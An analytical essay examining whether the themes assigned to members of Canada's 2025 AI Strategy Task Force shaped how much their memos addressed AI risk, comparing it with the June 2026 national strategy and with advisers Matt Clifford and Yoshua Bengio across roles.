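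Solomon defended the short deadline by saying that government suffers from "committee-itis", as BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada’s AI Task Force* reported. In an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), civil liberties and human rights groups asked him to extend the consultation to February 2026 and appoint a more representative Task Force. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thought the membership "skewed towards industry voices", according to CKOM. The strategy came out in June 2026, so there would have been time for the longer consultation.

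The rush makes the mandates easier to compare. All the members worked for the same minister under the same deadline, so differences in their advice cannot be due to the year or the government.

### What each group wrote about risk

The 28 members of Canada's AI task force submitted 32 memos, 348 pages in all. A reporter at BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, read them all for *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* and picked out three ideas from each member. Sorting those ideas by whether they would protect people from AI gives a rough picture, though another reader might sort one or two of them differently.

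| Theme | Members | Ideas BetaKit picked | Ideas for protecting people from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI and public trust | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Security | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Adoption | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Commercialisation and scaling | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 9 | 0 |

The assigned subject clearly influenced how much members wrote about protection, but it did not lead the safety group to write about catastrophe. None of BetaKit's 84 ideas, from any theme, mentions biological weapons, mass harm or loss of human control over AI. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI task force is split*, examined the memos specifically for their treatment of risk and also reported no such mentions. Both journalists had to be selective, so they could have missed a paragraph deep in a long memo, but they probably would not have missed a prominent recommendation.

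The safety group wrote mainly about harms that Canadians already encounter. Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student, wanted to ban some uses, including real-time biometric surveillance and systems that judge guilt. Mary Wells, an engineering dean, proposed "red lines" for uses whose risks are too severe and too poorly understood. She also proposed a human in the loop for AI agents doing critical work, the idea that comes closest to addressing loss of control. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of the Canadian developer Cohere, suggested a common list of risks, limited to those that people can see and measure and that cause material harm. These limits would exclude most disasters that have not yet happened.

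Taylor Owen, who runs a media and technology research centre at McGill University, gave the fullest answer in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*. He recommended reviving two lapsed bills, on online harms and on consumer privacy, and applying the online harms bill to AI companies. A new Digital Safety Commission could then audit algorithms and punish violations. Companies would have to assess and reduce "systemic risks" before and after releasing a system, and a footnote points to the European rules for the most capable general-purpose models. This duty could be stretched to cover help with weapons, but Owen's examples are child abuse images, fraud, deepfakes and chatbots that fail people in a mental health crisis, so the memo rates as "absent" on the attention scale.

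Part of the explanation is that ministers asked about trust, and Owen supported the case for regulation with polls showing that Canadians worry about privacy, election misinformation and their children's use of chatbots. But the wording of the questions left room for larger dangers. A member of the public answered one of the same questions by urging the government to treat long-term, large-scale harm as "a central planning scenario" (arcanistzed, in *Canada's AI Strategy Should be Focused on Responsible Innovation*). Half of Canadians also regard AI as a threat to humanity, according to a survey that the government later cited in its strategy. Owen explained that because the theme was broad, the memo would concentrate on what Owen considered the core duties of a democratic government.

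The security group shows the effect of the question better, because one of its members came from an organisation devoted to catastrophic risk. Sam Ramadori is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design and can oversee other AI systems. BetaKit lists Ramadori's main ideas as a coalition of middle powers to build their own AI, a public fund to invest in technology with both civilian and military uses, and a few large bets on Canadian companies. Hemmadi also lists a plan to protect energy and data infrastructure from attack. These proposals do not reflect LawZero's focus on safe AI.

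Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's signals intelligence agency, had the same theme but focused more on the danger. Bruce wanted minimum security terms for companies that run large or widely used models, with independent assessments and compulsory reports of "critical incidents and near-misses". Bruce also proposed adding security to the work of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The group's third member, technology company founder James Neufeld, wrote partly about grants that keep "zombie" companies alive, which had little to do with the security questions.

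### The same question, different remedies

The theme had much less influence on which remedies members preferred. Within the safety group, Pineau recommended relying on existing laws, with a federal unit to help each department write rules for its own sector. Adeyemi wanted prohibitions and a regulator with powers to enforce them. Hemmadi found a similar split across the whole Task Force, where industry groups favoured light-touch regulation and academics wanted legislation.

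Some members outside the safety group also had views on regulation. Daniel Debow, who chairs the pro-growth group Build Canada and wrote on adoption, advised against any new AI rules, or at most "clear and lightweight" ones. Benjamin Bergen, then head of a lobby group for growing technology companies, argued that it was too late for Canada to influence the most advanced models and too early to regulate uses that did not yet exist. This is a serious argument for a country that imports most of its AI, but it would also justify inaction by nearly every government except the American and Chinese ones.

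Some members of the growth groups disagreed. Cari Covent, who had worked in retail and wrote on adoption, wanted a national system to track and investigate AI accidents. Olivier Blais, an AI consultant in the same group, proposed a Canadian trust label for generative AI. BetaKit's selection includes neither idea, which is a reason not to read the zeros in the table too literally.

The published memos also show how much a host department can change advice after receiving it. ISED used several language models to sort the memos and consultation responses, had staff check the results, and took some wording for its summary directly from the models' output. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Michael Geist (2026) ran the 32 memos through two other AI systems and compared the results with the official summary. He found that the experts disagreed about how far to regulate, while the department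 presented trust as a settled aim. The memos that Hemmadi describes support this reading, so it doesn't depend on the reliability of the AI systems Geist used. A researcher who read only the summary would have concluded that the question produced agreement.

### Experts on their own subjects

The main weakness of the Task Force as a test is that Solomon did not assign the themes at random. The government said members would give recommendations on their "respective areas of expertise". Owen had already advised a Liberal government on what became its online harms policy, and recommended an online harms law. The founders and investors assigned to growth wrote about capital, taxes and government purchasing. If Solomon had swapped the two groups' themes, the investors might have written about safety as reluctantly as Debow did, and Owen might have brought online harms into a memo on commercialisation.

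The experiment with forensic psychologists avoided this problem because researchers randomly assigned them to the prosecution or the defence. Solomon could have done something similar with little extra work by asking every member for one more page on a randomly chosen theme. Without that, Ramadori, LawZero's co-president, is the most useful case because his theme differed from his employer's main concern. Even his case only partly separates the theme from the adviser, since he may know a good deal about defence and investment, and may have expected others to cover loss of control.

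### What ministers took up in June 2026

ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which the government calls AI for All, draws on several of the themes. On the safety group's subjects, ministers promised new privacy and online safety laws, including protection for people who use chatbots. They also promised a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, similar to what Blais had suggested in the adoption group. The chapter on protection omits the bans and the independent AI regulator that Adeyemi and Wells wanted.

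The growth groups did better on funding. Ministers committed C$500 million to a fund that can take stakes in Canadian technology companies and C$700 million to affordable computing power for smaller firms. Ajay Agrawal, an economist in the scaling group, had proposed five "moonshot" projects, with shorter waits for health care as one possible goal. The government announced a programme of AI "missions", starting with C$200 million for health. Patrick Pichette of the investment firm Inovia, which has a stake in Cohere, had asked ministers to name national champions such as Cohere, and the strategy presents Cohere as one of two Canadian organisations at the frontier. Several of these ideas may already have been government policy, so the resemblance does not prove that the advice led the government to adopt them.

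The government also went beyond its advisers on severe risk. It gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million to track emerging risks and evaluate models, the same amount it gave a programme for creative artists. It also promised to work with frontier AI companies to protect Canadians and critical systems against "cyber and national security threats" from advanced AI. On a generous reading, that puts the strategy on the top step of the attention scale, though the strategy does not explain how an attack might happen. In Britain in 2021, ministers likewise added long-term risk to a strategy after their outside council had left it out.

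Timing could explain the addition, since Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model two months before the strategy appeared because of the model's hacking ability. Bruce's memo is another possible source. The government also praised LawZero as a leader in keeping increasingly capable AI aligned with human interests, the subject LawZero's co-president had the least occasion to discuss on the Task Force.

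### Matt Clifford at Bletchley and after

Two people have each advised governments on AI under more than one mandate, so it is possible to compare mandates while holding the person constant. Matt Clifford, the British technology investor, helped prepare the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Governments there, including the American and Chinese ones, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Fourteen months later, Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan devoted four of its 50 recommendations to safety and said little about the dangers.

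The question seems to have had a strong effect, since Clifford had plainly heard the arguments about catastrophe. But governments, not Clifford, negotiated and signed the Bletchley text, so it is poor evidence of Clifford's personal opinions, whereas the growth plan was Clifford's own advice. Ministers had also changed in between, and Clifford could leave the worst risks to the new safety institute, whose expansion the plan supported. The new mandate led Clifford to write less about catastrophic risk but did not change the practical recommendation, at least where it did not conflict with the growth agenda.

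### Yoshua Bengio in three roles

Bengio co-chaired Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which was set up in 2019 to advise on global leadership and growth. He then led the International AI Safety Report, which covers weapons and loss of control at length.

The subjects Bengio covered in each role match its mandate, but his opinions also changed between the two roles. After ChatGPT, he became one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe, so the change of subject alone is weak evidence of the mandate's effect.

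Bengio offers a cleaner comparison because he addressed AI risk both as an individual and as chair of the safety report at around the same time. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. His concern was much the same in the safety report, which governments commissioned that November, but its mandate allowed it to present evidence and not to recommend any policy.

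The third role began in October 2026, when Bengio joined Prime Minister Mark Carney's new National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which must advise on both growth and safety. If the council's advice is mostly about growth, it will be hard to argue that its members had never thought about catastrophe, because Bengio is one of them. Bengio also has a potential conflict of interest, because Canada and Germany are backing LawZero with $300 million, according to a story linked from BetaKit's report on the council's launch.

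Agrawal and Pichette may provide the better test. Both sat in the Task Force's scaling group in 2025, and the ideas BetaKit picked from their memos are all about growth. Both now belong to a council that must also advise on safety. If they endorse a recommendation to test frontier models, the new mandate could explain it, since they had no reason to recommend testing under the old one. But the influence of other members could also explain it, because Agrawal and Pichette now discuss these questions with Bengio.
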